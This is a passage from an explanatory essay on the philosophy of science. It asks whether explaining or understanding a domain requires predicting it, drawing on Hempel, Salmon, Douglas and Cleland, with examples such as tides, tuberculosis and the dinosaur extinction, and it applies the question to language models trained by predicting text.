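# Can a model understand a domain it cannot predict well, and how would we tell?

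## What predicting, explaining and understanding a domain mean

People use scientific theories and computer models mainly to find out things they do not yet know about a domain and to learn why it behaves as it does. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel traced scientific inquiry to two similar but separate motives, the practical wish to foresee and control events, and intellectual curiosity. A model that serves one purpose well often serves the other too, but some models predict well without explaining much, and others explain well without predicting much. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what to make of these exceptions, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now have much the same argument about systems that learn by predicting.

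The tides are an exception in one direction, because people could roughly predict them long before Isaac Newton explained them. *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) recounts that sailors had connected the tides with the Moon since ancient times. In 725 the English monk Bede reported 684 tides in twelve lunar months, where the Sun's rhythm would have produced 708, and he noticed that the tide lags behind the Moon by a different interval at each place. A thirteenth-century table from St Albans put the flood at London Bridge 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon crossed the meridian (the north–south line overhead) at new and full moon, and added 48 minutes for each day after that. The new moon crosses the meridian at about noon, so three days later a boatman would add 2 hours 24 minutes and expect the flood at about 6.12 in the evening. The compiler had assumed the interval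 instead of measuring it, but others refined the method, and before Newton published his theory Henry Philips had added a correction of up to 45 minutes that rose and fell over 15 days. Hughes (2005), a doctoral thesis on the history of tide tables, found that people used the Moon's position to predict the tides for over a thousand years.

None of them knew why the rule of thumb worked. Bede thought the Moon blew on the water. Galileo rejected the Moon's influence and explained the tides by the Earth's own motions, but his mechanism produced one high tide a day, and most coasts have two. Any boatman using the rule of thumb would have predicted the tides better. The cause became known only with Newton's theory of gravitation, according to NOAA's *Tides and Tidal Currents*.

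Tuberculosis is an exception in the other direction. Physicians know that an airborne bacterium causes it and which antibiotics kill that bacterium. About a quarter of the world's people have been infected, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Tuberculosis* (2026) that 5 to 10 per cent of them will eventually fall ill. Physicians can sort patients by risk, since HIV, diabetes, undernutrition and tobacco all raise it. But given two infected patients of the same age and in similar health, they cannot predict which of them, if either, will develop the disease.

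Most people would probably say the physician has the better understanding, although the sailor has predicted much more accurately. Whether they would be right depends on what they mean by the words.

### Prediction, explanation and understanding

In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, the philosopher Heather Douglas treats a prediction as a claim about something the predictor does not yet know. Forecasts about the future are the most familiar kind. But a palaeontologist also makes a prediction when she names the kind of fossil that a layer of rock she has not yet examined will hold, though the animal died millions of years ago and even if a colleague has already seen the fossil without telling her. Douglas contrasts prediction with accommodation, which is fitting an account to evidence already in hand. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, she gives prediction more weight as evidence,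 because a theorist who already knows the answer may have bent the theory to fit it.

The minimum standard for predicting whether an event will happen is the base rate, which is how often the event happens in general. For example, by WHO's figures, 50 to 100 of every 1,000 people who carry the tuberculosis bacterium will fall ill. Someone who predicts that all 1,000 will stay well will be right 900 to 950 times without distinguishing between them. A physician's forecasts should therefore be judged by how much they improve on that result.

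For quantities, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. Suppose that four high tides reach 4, 5, 7 and 8 metres. Guessing the average of 6 metres each time gives squared errors that add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. A model that predicts 5, 5, 7 and 7 metres has squared errors of 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. It removes eight tenths of the squared error, so R² = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. On new data a model can do worse than the average, and R² is then negative.

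An explanation answers the question of why something happened or why a regularity holds. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops before it rises because the heat reaches the glass first and the tube expands. They also explain a regularity: light obeys the law of refraction because it travels as a wave, and all waves of that type obey the law. Hempel later distinguished these questions from "why" questions that ask for reasons to believe something. If someone asks why a hurricane should be expected to veer out into the Atlantic, a proper answer gives grounds for believing that it will, which need not be the causes of its doing so. Similarly, the boatman at London Bridge can give a good reason to believe that the flood will come at 6.12, since the rule has held before, but he can't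 explain why it comes at that hour and no other.

Understanding is a grasp of how a domain works. One person can write down an explanation and hand it to another, but understanding can't be passed on that way, and the sailor would not gain it by carrying a copy of Newton's *Principia* on board. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), start from the common idea that to understand is to see how things connect, which seems to imply that understanding comes in degrees. They also insist that a claim to understand needs a definite target. The physician understands how the bacterium causes disease and how treatment stops it, but she has a much weaker grasp of what decides which infected people fall ill, and that is where her forecasts fail. Someone who holds that understanding and prediction go together can therefore argue that she is no exception, because she predicts badly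 exactly where she understands badly. That reply has some force, but it works only if her forecasts fail because of ignorance and not because of something in the disease that would defeat any forecaster.

The feeling of understanding is separate from understanding itself. Douglas reports the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that hindsight and overconfidence alone can produce this feeling once people know the outcome.

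In this debate, "model" can mean a theory, such as Newton's; a fitted statistical model, which is a formula with coefficients adjusted to data, such as a risk score for tuberculosis; or an AI system. Nobody supposes that a formula understands anything, so for theories and statistical models the question is whether the people who use them come to understand the domain. An AI system might itself understand the domain. Chen and colleagues point out that we then have to specify which system we mean: the trained network alone, the network with a search engine attached, or the network together with the person prompting it.

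### Three kinds of question

People ask models different kinds of question, and one is what will happen. A dependable pattern is enough to answer it, whether or not the pattern reflects a cause. A falling barometer, one of Douglas's examples, is a good sign of rain, and that is enough for someone who wants to know whether to expect rain.

Now suppose someone asks what would happen if they pushed the needle down by hand. A low needle goes with rain in the weather records, but pushing it down will not cause rain. The question is about an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) adds the condition that any change in the effect must come only through the variable being set. The standard case is a randomised experiment. If a lottery decides which patients get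 a drug, those patients do not differ systematically from the rest in age, wealth or anything else that might account for their recovery.

The remaining kind of question is about what would have happened in a single past case had something been different. A claim about this is called a counterfactual, though philosophers often use the word more broadly to include claims about interventions. WHO's *Tuberculosis* (2025) estimates that about two thirds of people who develop the disease die without proper treatment. Suppose that a patient takes the antibiotics and recovers. They may not have saved his life, because about a third of patients would have survived anyway, and he may have been one of them. Experiments on any number of other people can establish what the treatment does for a group without establishing whether it saved him.

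A good theory can answer questions that no record of past observations covers. If the Moon were twice as far away, its tide-raising force would be one eighth as strong, because that force falls off with the cube of the distance. Nobody will ever move the Moon that far, but we can work out the effect from Newton's theory with a one-line calculation, whereas the St Albans table contains nothing that bears on it.

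### Criteria of understanding, and where poor prediction is fatal

Hempel held that an explanation gives understanding by showing, from general laws and the particular circumstances, that one should have expected the event. Anyone who had such an explanation in time could have used it to forecast the event, so a persistent failure to forecast counts directly against the claim to understand. The physician does badly by this standard, because given what she knew about each infected patient, she should have expected that patient to stay well, including those who became ill.

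James Woodward, another philosopher of science, holds that someone understands an outcome if they can say how it would have differed had its causes been different. On this account, someone can understand a domain and still forecast it poorly. The physician knows what would happen to the death rate if the antibiotics ran out, though she cannot name the people who will need them. But she would lack understanding if she answered such what-if questions wrongly, and her answers are also predictions, about the results of experiments instead of undisturbed events.

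De Regt and Dieks (2003) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that understanding depends on whether a theory is intelligible to the people who use it, which varies with context and can change over time. As Douglas describes their view, people who find a theory intelligible can see intuitively what follows from it. For example, someone with a feel for gravitation can tell that tides will be larger when the Sun and Moon pull along the same line, without being able to calculate their height. Not knowing the height doesn't count against their understanding, but having no idea whether the tides would be larger or smaller surely would.

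Douglas requires an explanation to lead to further predictions that someone can test, but unlike Hempel, she does not require that it could have predicted the event it explains. Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots names a cause, but it fails as science because it leads to no such predictions, or to none that hold up when checked against other animals. Scientists should abandon an explanation if its predictions all fail.

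Prediction matters on all these views, but they disagree about which predictions have to succeed. Hempel requires that the event itself be predictable. Woodward would accept successful predictions about interventions, and Douglas would accept success on any fair test that the explanation suggests. When someone reports that a model "predicts badly", they are usually referring to only one kind of prediction.

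Researchers also dispute whether success at a task constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that calculate how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83 per cent of the test questions right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and gets only 76 per cent right because the formula leaves out air friction. If understanding is the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If the score is evidence of something inside the program, one may prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. A wider test can also favour EQUATION on performance alone. Given a time of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 31 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing unless someone measured that case. Which program ranks higher can therefore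 depend on the test questions, and a single accuracy figure does not show this.

### Models that learn by predicting text

All this has become pressing for AI because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely by having them predict text. A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the network a passage with the continuation hidden. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would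 have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. These are predictions in Douglas's sense, although the text may be centuries old and many people may have read it. Developers usually train the network further afterwards, for instance to follow instructions, but most of what it has absorbed about the world comes from this first stage.

That procedure is defined without reference to understanding, and researchers disagree about whether understanding arises from it anyway. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes the two sides. One side pointed to what the models could do, and some on that side argued that meaning comes from a word's role among other words, which text can teach. The other side held that training on text conveys the form of language without its meaning, so a network might use the word "tickle"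 correctly without ever having felt one. In a 2022 survey, 51 per cent of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. Models have improved greatly since, but in July 2025 Keyon Vafa, who tests AI models at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that his field had no consensus on what it would mean for something to understand.

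Predicting text about a domain is a different task from predicting the domain. A language model is trained to predict sentences about tuberculosis, for example, and it can become very good at this without being able to tell which patients will fall ill. It might then describe the disease faultlessly but forecast individual cases no better than the base rate. A physician is in the same position, but people take for granted that she understands the disease she describes, while they dispute whether the model does.

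## Whether explaining an event means one could have predicted it

The tuberculosis physician can explain why a patient is ill, although she couldn't have predicted that he would be. Whether that is a fault in her explanation depends on what an explanation has to do. Hempel held that it must show that the event was to be expected, and in 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim stated this view precisely enough for other philosophers to criticize it.

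### Explaining an event by deducing it

Hempel and Oppenheim explain why the mercury in a thermometer drops before it rises. Their explanation combines antecedent conditions, which held before the event or at the same time, with general laws. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that someone has just put it into hot water. The laws are that mercury and glass expand as they warm, that mercury expands considerably more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. Together, these imply that the column will first drop and then rise. On their account, an explanation is an argument from statements of the conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and the laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, to a description of the event, E. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law".

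A sound explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. The description of the event follows logically from the conditions and laws.
2. The premises include at least one general law, and the deduction fails without it.
3. The premises have empirical content, so that someone could in principle test them by observation or experiment.
4. The premises are all true.

Requiring a law excludes valid arguments that explain nothing. Hempel pointed out that if soap bubbles first expanded and then receded, it follows that they first expanded. But this doesn't explain why they did. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for an explanation's premises, rather than their truth. But then an explanation could stop being correct when new evidence came in, whereas we would ordinarily say that it had never been correct.

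A law, in this scheme, is more than a true generalisation. Suppose every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald. Hempel observes that this doesn't explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald, and gives us no reason to think another man would be bald if he were a member. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure implies that the oxygen in a particular cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it that way.

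The same deduction from laws and conditions is a prediction if someone makes it before the thermometer's mercury drops and an explanation if she makes it after seeing the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim called this difference pragmatic because it depends on what the person knows at the time, not on the argument. They also held that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have predicted the event from it. For example, they classed the explanation that a car overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed as incomplete. It includes no laws and leaves out most of the conditions that mattered, so nobody could have predicted the accident from it alone.

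The scheme fits some of the best explanations in physics. Galileo and well-diggers were puzzled that a suction pump can't raise water more than about 34 feet. As Hempel tells the story, Galileo's pupil Torricelli explained the limit by the weight of the air, which presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe until the column weighs as much as the air can support. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a mercury column of about 34/14, or 2.4, feet, and Torricelli found that it did. His theory also implied that the column should be shorter at the top of a mountain, where there is less air above. A few years later, Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, and his readings on the way up and down agreed with the theory.

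### Explanations that only make an event probable

Most laws outside physics have exceptions, and Hempel's 1965 essay adds a statistical version of the scheme for them. In his example, John Jones recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. No law guarantees that everyone who takes penicillin recovers, but a high proportion of patients do. Hempel writes this statistical law as p(R, S·P) = r, where r is the probability of recovery (R) for people who have the infection (S) and take penicillin (P). The law and the facts about Jones don't entail that he recovers, but they give his recovery a probability of r.

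Hempel accepts such an argument as an explanation only if r is fairly close to 1. He declined to name a minimum, such as 0.8, because any figure would be arbitrary. If somebody draws a ball from an urn of 999 white balls and one black one, the urn's contents explain drawing a white ball, which had a probability of 0.999, but not drawing the black one.

Statistical explanations also need a safeguard that deductions don't, because different sets of true premises can make the same event nearly certain or very unlikely. If Jones's infection belongs to a strain that resists penicillin, he is unlikely to recover quickly, even though most people who take penicillin do recover. Valid deductions don't have this problem, because they stay valid whatever premises we add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* gives his example of a similar problem in forecasting. Of patients with sound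 hearts who have their appendix out, 93 per cent recover uneventfully, but only 8 per cent of patients in their eighties with serious kidney failure and a ruptured appendix do.

A forecaster avoids the problem by using everything she knows. Someone explaining a patient's recovery can't do this, because she already knows that he recovered and would be deducing the recovery from itself. Hempel therefore introduced the requirement of maximal specificity, under which the explanation must place the patient in a class so narrow that nothing else known about him, apart from the outcome, would change the probability of recovery. So whether a statistical explanation is acceptable depends on what people know at the time.

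Hempel's account requires a statistical explanation to make the event highly probable. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, each of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails has a probability of 1/1,024, so the account can't explain whichever one comes up. It can explain why each of the other sequences didn't come up, since the probability of that was 1,023/1,024 in each case. Together, those facts imply which sequence did come up, yet the account still can't explain it. Hempel accepted this as an inevitable feature of statistical explanation, but it could just as well be a sign that an explanation doesn't need to make the event highly probable.

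### Predictions that explain nothing

Critics attacked the symmetry thesis throughout the late 1950s and early 1960s. Hempel replied by dividing it into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and left open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, his history of this period of the debate, uses the tides as a counterexample to the claim that any prediction that fits the scheme also explains the event. If we treat the boatman's rule of thumb as a strict law, he could have deduced the time of the flood at London Bridge from the rule and the Moon's position, as the scheme requires, but he still had no explanation of it. Salmon makes the same point with a barometer. If a storm always followed a sharp fall in the reading, we could deduce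 the storm from the reading, but the reading wouldn't explain the storm, since the state of the atmosphere causes both.

Hempel had considered a case much like the barometer. Small whitish spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, are an early symptom of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but we wouldn't say the patient developed a fever because he had the spots. Hempel suggested that we hesitate to call the spots an explanation because we doubt that the disease always follows them. Perhaps a small local dose of the virus would produce spots and nothing else, in which case the generalisation would be reliable in practice but would not be a law. The same reply works for the barometer, since no storm follows when someone pushes the needle down by hand.

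Deducing a fact from a law and a set of conditions doesn't always explain it, as the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example shows. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole on level ground casts a 10-metre shadow. We can explain the length of the shadow by deducing it from the height of the pole, the position of the Sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. We can use the same law to deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but the pole isn't 10 metres tall because of its shadow. Salmon suggests the difference is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse, whereas a deduction can run in either direction. Hempel had also declined to require that the conditions come before the event, so an astronomer could "explain" an eclipse by the positions of the Earth, Sun and Moon some time after it.

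People also seem to make sound predictions without using any law. In Salmon's example, a man who has eaten several tasteless figs from a tree warns a friend not to try another. The figs he has eaten give him good grounds for the warning, but they don't explain why the next one is tasteless. Hempel left the question open because theorists of probability disagreed about such inferences. On some theories, the man must be assuming that his figs are a random sample of the tree's fruit, and that assumption is itself a statistical law, while on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory the inference needs no law. The flagpole example settles the question either way, because it shows that a prediction can rest on good laws and still explain nothing.

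### Explanations that nobody could have used as predictions

The claim that every explanation could have been a prediction is harder to refute. The philosopher Michael Scriven was among those who tried, using the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Paresis develops only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, so when a patient develops it, a doctor will explain it by the untreated infection. But by Salmon's figure, only about 25 per cent of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the infection beforehand should have predicted that the patient would not get the disease.

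Hempel replied that the doctor has not explained the disease. Because paresis is a rare consequence of syphilis, the infection alone can't account for it. The infection is only a necessary condition, and a necessary condition doesn't in general explain anything. Otherwise we could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by saying he had bought a ticket. Similarly, he held that a diagnosis of pneumonia, which most patients survive, doesn't by itself explain a patient's death. If the doctor adds that the pneumonia was very severe and the patient old or weak, she may have a statistical explanation, but she could have forecast the death with the same probability from the same facts. The position is consistent, but it implies that the tuberculosis physician hasn't explained why any of her patients fell ill, and most people would say that she has explained at least part of it.

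Another objection, from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, was that no scientist had used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, although many competent scientists thought it explained a great deal. Hempel replied by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of evolution. The story describes how dinosaurs appeared at one time and died out at another, but it explains neither event. Whatever explanation we have comes from the theory of mutation and natural selection. That theory doesn't tell us why the particular kinds of dinosaur came into existence. It may help explain why they died out, but only if we add many hypotheses about their bodies, surroundings and competitors. Hypotheses specific enough to explain the extinction, even as merely probable, could also have been used to predict it. Hempel thought Toulmin's argument persuades us because we mistake a narrative for an explanation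 and overestimate how much detail the theory can explain.

Two more of Scriven's cases were harder for Hempel to answer. In one, a man kills his unfaithful wife, and we explain the killing by his intense jealousy. His friends may have known that he was jealous, but only the killing shows that he was jealous enough to kill. In the other, a bridge collapses, and the cause could be an excessive load, external damage or metal fatigue. Investigators rule out the first two and find signs of fatigue. Because the bridge fell, they can conclude that the fatigue was severe enough to bring it down, which they had no way of knowing before the collapse.

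Hempel accepted all of this but denied that it refuted him. He had claimed that if someone had known the facts in the explanation beforehand, she could have predicted the event. Scriven had shown that sometimes nobody does know them beforehand, but the conditional can still be true. Scriven also had not shown that such knowledge is impossible, and engineers might one day measure fatigue well enough to tell that a bridge is about to fall.

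Hempel called explanations of this type self-evidencing, because the event being explained provides an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the premises. Astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere, which absorb light of certain wavelengths. Often the lines are their only evidence that those elements are there. This would be circular if the astronomers were trying to prove that the lines exist, but they already know that and want to know why, and the explanation does not include the lines' existence among its premises. The evidence for the elements can also be strong, if established theory implies that only those elements could produce the lines.

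He then applied the idea to skin cancer, a case with the same structure as paresis. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes some skin cancers, but most people exposed to it don't develop one. Hempel supposed that some people are radiation-sensitive and that sensitive people develop cancer when exposed. If a man has been exposed and has developed a cancer, we have reason to think he is sensitive, and the exposure and the sensitivity together explain the cancer. Before he fell ill, we knew only about the exposure. With a separate test for sensitivity, doctors could predict the disease.

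The trouble with this reply is that whenever an event surprises us, we can suppose that we would have predicted it had we known of some hidden condition. Until someone finds an independent test for radiation sensitivity, calling a person "radiation-sensitive" means little more than that he gets cancer when exposed. The reply is convincing for the bridge, because engineers know what metal fatigue is and can look for it, but much less so where nobody can say what the hidden condition might be.

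There may also be no hidden condition. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that under quantum theory we cannot predict when a particular radioactive atom will emit a particle, yet we can explain the emission completely once it has happened. Hempel answered that the laws of decay give only a probability, which is the same before the event as after it. Someone who claims to have a complete explanation afterwards has included the emission itself among the premises. On Hempel's account, we can explain an emission only as well as we could have predicted it, so nothing explains an emission that was improbable.

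### Making a difference to the probability

Salmon rejected Hempel's requirement that a statistical explanation make the event highly probable. Suppose a man with a cold takes vitamin C and recovers within a week. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, so under Hempel's scheme the vitamin C seems to explain his recovery. But almost everyone recovers from a cold within a week anyway. Salmon concluded that high probability isn't enough for an explanation, and that a factor helps explain an event only if it changes the event's probability. He called this relation statistical relevance.

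An explanation doesn't have to make the event probable either. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with a neurotic symptom lose it without treatment, and 45 lose it with psychotherapy. A patient who begins psychotherapy will probably keep the symptom. But if he loses it, the therapy is at least part of the explanation, because it raised his chances from 30 to 45 per cent. If 90 of every 100 patients lost the symptom with or without therapy, the therapy wouldn't explain a patient's recovery. Salmon observes that this is why researchers compare a treated group with an untreated one.

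A strict deduction can also fail as an explanation because it relies on irrelevant facts. John Jones, a man, has taken his wife's birth-control pills all year and has not become pregnant. Men who regularly take the pills never become pregnant, so we can deduce that he would not. The deduction satisfies the 1948 conditions, but the pills have nothing to do with why he isn't pregnant.

By Salmon's standard the doctor does explain her patient's paresis, because untreated syphilis gives him a 25 per cent chance of the disease, well above the chance for a randomly chosen person. An explanation no longer has to lead us to expect the event, but it still has to improve our predictions. Suppose that 40 people in a town of 1,000 have untreated syphilis and that 10 of them will develop paresis. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives everyone a 1 per cent chance, and her squared errors add up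 to 10 × 0.99² + 990 × 0.01² = 9.9. A forecaster who knows who is infected gives those 40 people a 25 per cent chance and everyone else none, and her squared errors add up to 10 × 0.75² + 30 × 0.25² = 7.5. Her R² is therefore 1 − 7.5/9.9, or about 0.24, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unaccounted for. She can't tell which of the 40 will develop the disease, but her forecasts are better than the base rate. They must be if the infection is relevant in Salmon's sense, because a relevant factor changes the probability of the event.

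Hempel could object that this account counts too much as explanation. Buying a sweepstakes ticket raises a man's chance of winning from zero to slightly above zero, so the ticket is statistically relevant, and Salmon would have to count it as part of the explanation of the win. Whether that is absurd depends on the question. If someone asks why this ticket-holder won and another didn't, the ticket doesn't explain the difference, because both had one. If she asks how a man who never gambles came to win a lottery, the purchase may be the explanation she wants. Similarly, syphilis explains why a patient developed paresis when his uninfected brother did not, but not why he developed it when another infected man did not. To explain that, the doctor would have to know something that also improved her forecasts within the infected group.

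Hempel's demand that an explanation lead us to expect the event is too strict in general, but something like it holds for the question "why this patient and not that one?" A doctor who can answer that question could also have told the patients apart beforehand, if she had made the right measurements. Hempel still held a form of his demand in 1968, when he wrote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an explanation has to show that the event was "nomically expectable", meaning that we could have expected it on the basis of laws.

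Salmon's verdict on the symmetry thesis depends on which explanations it covers. If it covers only strict deductions, he thinks the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction has no possible counterexample, because the conclusion of a valid argument always follows from its premises. The claim that every prediction could have served as an explanation fails even then, and the barometer and the tides are counterexamples. If the thesis also covers statistical explanations, the claim about explanations fails too, and paresis is a strong counterexample. So the thesis holds only in the trivial sense that a person could have deduced the event from the facts that explain it, which she may have had no way of knowing.

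### Explaining the remote past

Research on the distant past further challenges the idea that explaining an event means one could have predicted it. Scientists in this field study single events that nobody can repeat, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, argues that these scientists accept or reject a hypothesis mainly for how well it explains the evidence, and that their explanations could not have served as predictions.

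Her main example is the hypothesis that a meteorite caused the extinction 65 million years ago. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, reported that a thin layer of clay from that time contained 30 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in many meteorites. The Alvarezes had not predicted the excess. They had measured iridium to find out how long the clay took to form, because it arrives in meteoritic dust at a steady rate. A volcano might also have brought iridium up from below, but geologists then found grains of quartz in the same clay, fractured in a way they had seen only at meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. The quartz and the iridium together convinced most of them that there had been an impact.

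Cleland argues that even today nobody could deduce from the impact that we would find excess iridium. The meteorite might have contained little of it, geological processes might have scattered it, or the surviving outcrops might be unrepresentative. So a missing trace is only weak evidence against an event. Geologists have found no excess iridium from the time of the Permian extinction, 250 million years ago, but they still take seriously the idea that a meteorite caused the extinction.

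The meteorite hypothesis also led to a prediction of sorts, that fossils of ammonites, a group of shelled sea creatures, should continue up to the clay and then stop if the meteorite had killed them. The palaeontologist Peter Ward looked for them in cliffs on the Spanish side of the Bay of Biscay, and the nearest ammonite he could find lay 10 metres below the clay. They seemed to have died out thousands of years too early for the meteorite to have killed them. Then he moved a short way up the coast to France and found ammonites right up to the boundary. Cleland calls expectations like Ward's vague prognostications. They help a scientist decide where to look, but they are too loose to refute a hypothesis when they fail. In her view, their success doesn't give a hypothesis any special support either, since the French ammonites would have been just as good evidence if Ward had found them by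 accident.

Hempel called historical explanations "explanation sketches", whose gaps scientists might one day fill with laws and further conditions. Cleland replies that this is an article of faith, because a long chain of causes connects an ancient event to its present traces, something could interfere at every link, and nobody knows enough about the links to write down the laws. She seems right about the practice of these sciences, but her examples bear on two different questions. One is whether scientists could have predicted the iridium and the fossils from the impact. The other, which Hempel's thesis is about, is whether someone who saw the meteorite coming could have predicted the extinctions. A well-informed observer would surely have expected a catastrophe, but could not have said which animals would survive it. The ammonites died out while their close relatives the nautiluses survived,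 and some palaeontologists think this was just luck. So the impact explains, in roughly the way Hempel wanted, why a mass extinction took place, but it explains the death of the ammonites only in Salmon's weaker way.

Cleland also gives a physical reason why people can be good at explaining the past and bad at predicting the future. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, lava, debris and a crater, and a geologist needs only a small part of this to conclude that a volcano erupted. That is how we know of an enormous eruption 2.1 million years ago in what is now Yellowstone National Park. Nobody can say with similar confidence when Vesuvius will next erupt, because an eruption depends on many interacting conditions, some poorly understood, and future events have left no traces. She calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination, an idea she takes from the philosopher David Lewis, and bases it on the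 irreversibility of most physical processes and the fact that waves spread outwards from their source. The asymmetry accounts well for our knowledge that an eruption happened, and it lets us explain the ash by the eruption. It helps less in explaining why the volcano erupted when it did, because a geologist would need to know the same conditions as a forecaster.

### Explanations that lead to new predictions

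After the symmetry thesis lost its defenders, philosophers of science largely stopped discussing prediction when they discussed explanation, and Douglas thinks they went too far. She points out that when Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in his 1965 book, he left out a paragraph in which he and Oppenheim had written that explanations matter because they have predictive force, which lets us anticipate new events and to some extent control them. Douglas wants to recover that idea without the logical symmetry that went with it.

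She argues that the thesis failed because it tied each explanation to a prediction of the event explained. Her own test is that an explanation must lead to further predictions. Torricelli's explanation of the pump passes because he could use it to predict what mercury would do. The theory of evolution also passes, although it never predicted a particular species. It leads biologists to expect certain kinds of fossil in rocks of a certain age, no human bones among those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and particular degrees of genetic similarity between species. The explanation that a fairy caused the event and will never return fails because it implies nothing further that anyone could look for.

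Predictions of this kind can also show that an explanation is wrong. Astronomers used Newton's laws both to explain the paths of the planets and to predict them. When Uranus departed from its predicted path, the laws were sound, but astronomers had left out one of the conditions, the pull of a then-unknown planet, Neptune. When Mercury departed from its predicted path, the law of gravity itself was wrong, and physicists had to replace it. In both cases the failed prediction showed that something in the explanation was false or missing, but not which part.

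A defender of pure explanation can ask why we should want predictions if we already understand. Douglas instead asks why we should want explanations if we could predict everything. She considers Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of the entire world and can calculate its whole past and future. Salmon argued in 1978 that we would still want explanations in the demon's position, because they give us knowledge of the mechanisms at work. He later conceded that the demon itself would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas answers that people, unlike the demon, have limited minds and can't keep track of the world's detail, so they need explanations to organise it and to think their way to predictions. They can then use those predictions to check the explanations, which they otherwise tend to find convincing in hindsight.

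Cleland and Douglas both want a hypothesis tested against evidence that nobody used in making it. They differ over whether someone has to say in advance what the evidence will be. Cleland denies that successful predictions do much to support historical hypotheses, but stresses that the decisive evidence often turns up after scientists have formed the hypothesis. Geologists were already considering a meteorite impact before 1980, for example, so they can't have shaped the idea to fit the iridium. The iridium evidence therefore has the main advantage that Douglas claims for prediction.

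Douglas and Cleland disagree more sharply about failure. Douglas holds that scientists should give up an explanation once its predictions have clearly and widely failed. Cleland describes a case in which scientists kept an explanation after a prediction failed. According to the snowball Earth hypothesis, ice covered the whole planet several times between about 850 and 555 million years ago. Some geologists reasoned that weathering would then have stopped, so no sediment would have formed for long periods. In 2002 a team working in Oman found layers of sediment between the glacial debris. Geologists kept the hypothesis and revised the details, because the prediction had depended on climate models with many speculative assumptions, any of which might have been wrong. This was reasonable and compatible with Douglas's rule, since one failed prediction is not widespread failure. But scientists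 who can always blame an assumption may never have to admit that an explanation has failed, and neither philosopher says how many failures are too many.

Three narrower requirements survive from the symmetry thesis. Anyone who can deduce an event from true laws and conditions could have predicted it by the same deduction if she had known them all in time. Anyone who explains an event by a factor that changed its probability should be able to use that factor to predict better than the base rate, though perhaps not by much. And an explanation of either kind should lead to some further prediction that could turn out wrong. The tuberculosis physician meets the two requirements that apply to her, since she can sort patients by risk and foresee what would happen without the antibiotics. She does not have to predict which infected patient will fall ill unless she also claims to know why one patient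 fell ill and another did not. Hempel would suspect that the difference depends on a condition she has not yet learned to measure. He may be right, but in some systems a forecaster who knows the laws exactly and measures the conditions very closely can still fail.

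## Why a well-understood system can resist prediction

Laplace's demon can forecast everything because it knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, has unlimited time to calculate, lives in a universe without chance, and keeps its forecasts to itself. A human forecaster who understands the laws perfectly may lack all the other advantages, and lacking any one of them can ruin a forecast.

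### What the laws leave unknown

Some events seem to happen by pure chance. Half of any large sample of radioactive iodine-131 decays in about eight days. A physicist who starts with a million atoms can predict that about 500,000 will remain after eight days, and she will rarely be wrong by more than a thousand or so. But, as Hanson pointed out, she can't predict when a particular atom will decay, and on the standard interpretation of quantum theory, nothing about the atom today determines when it will decay.

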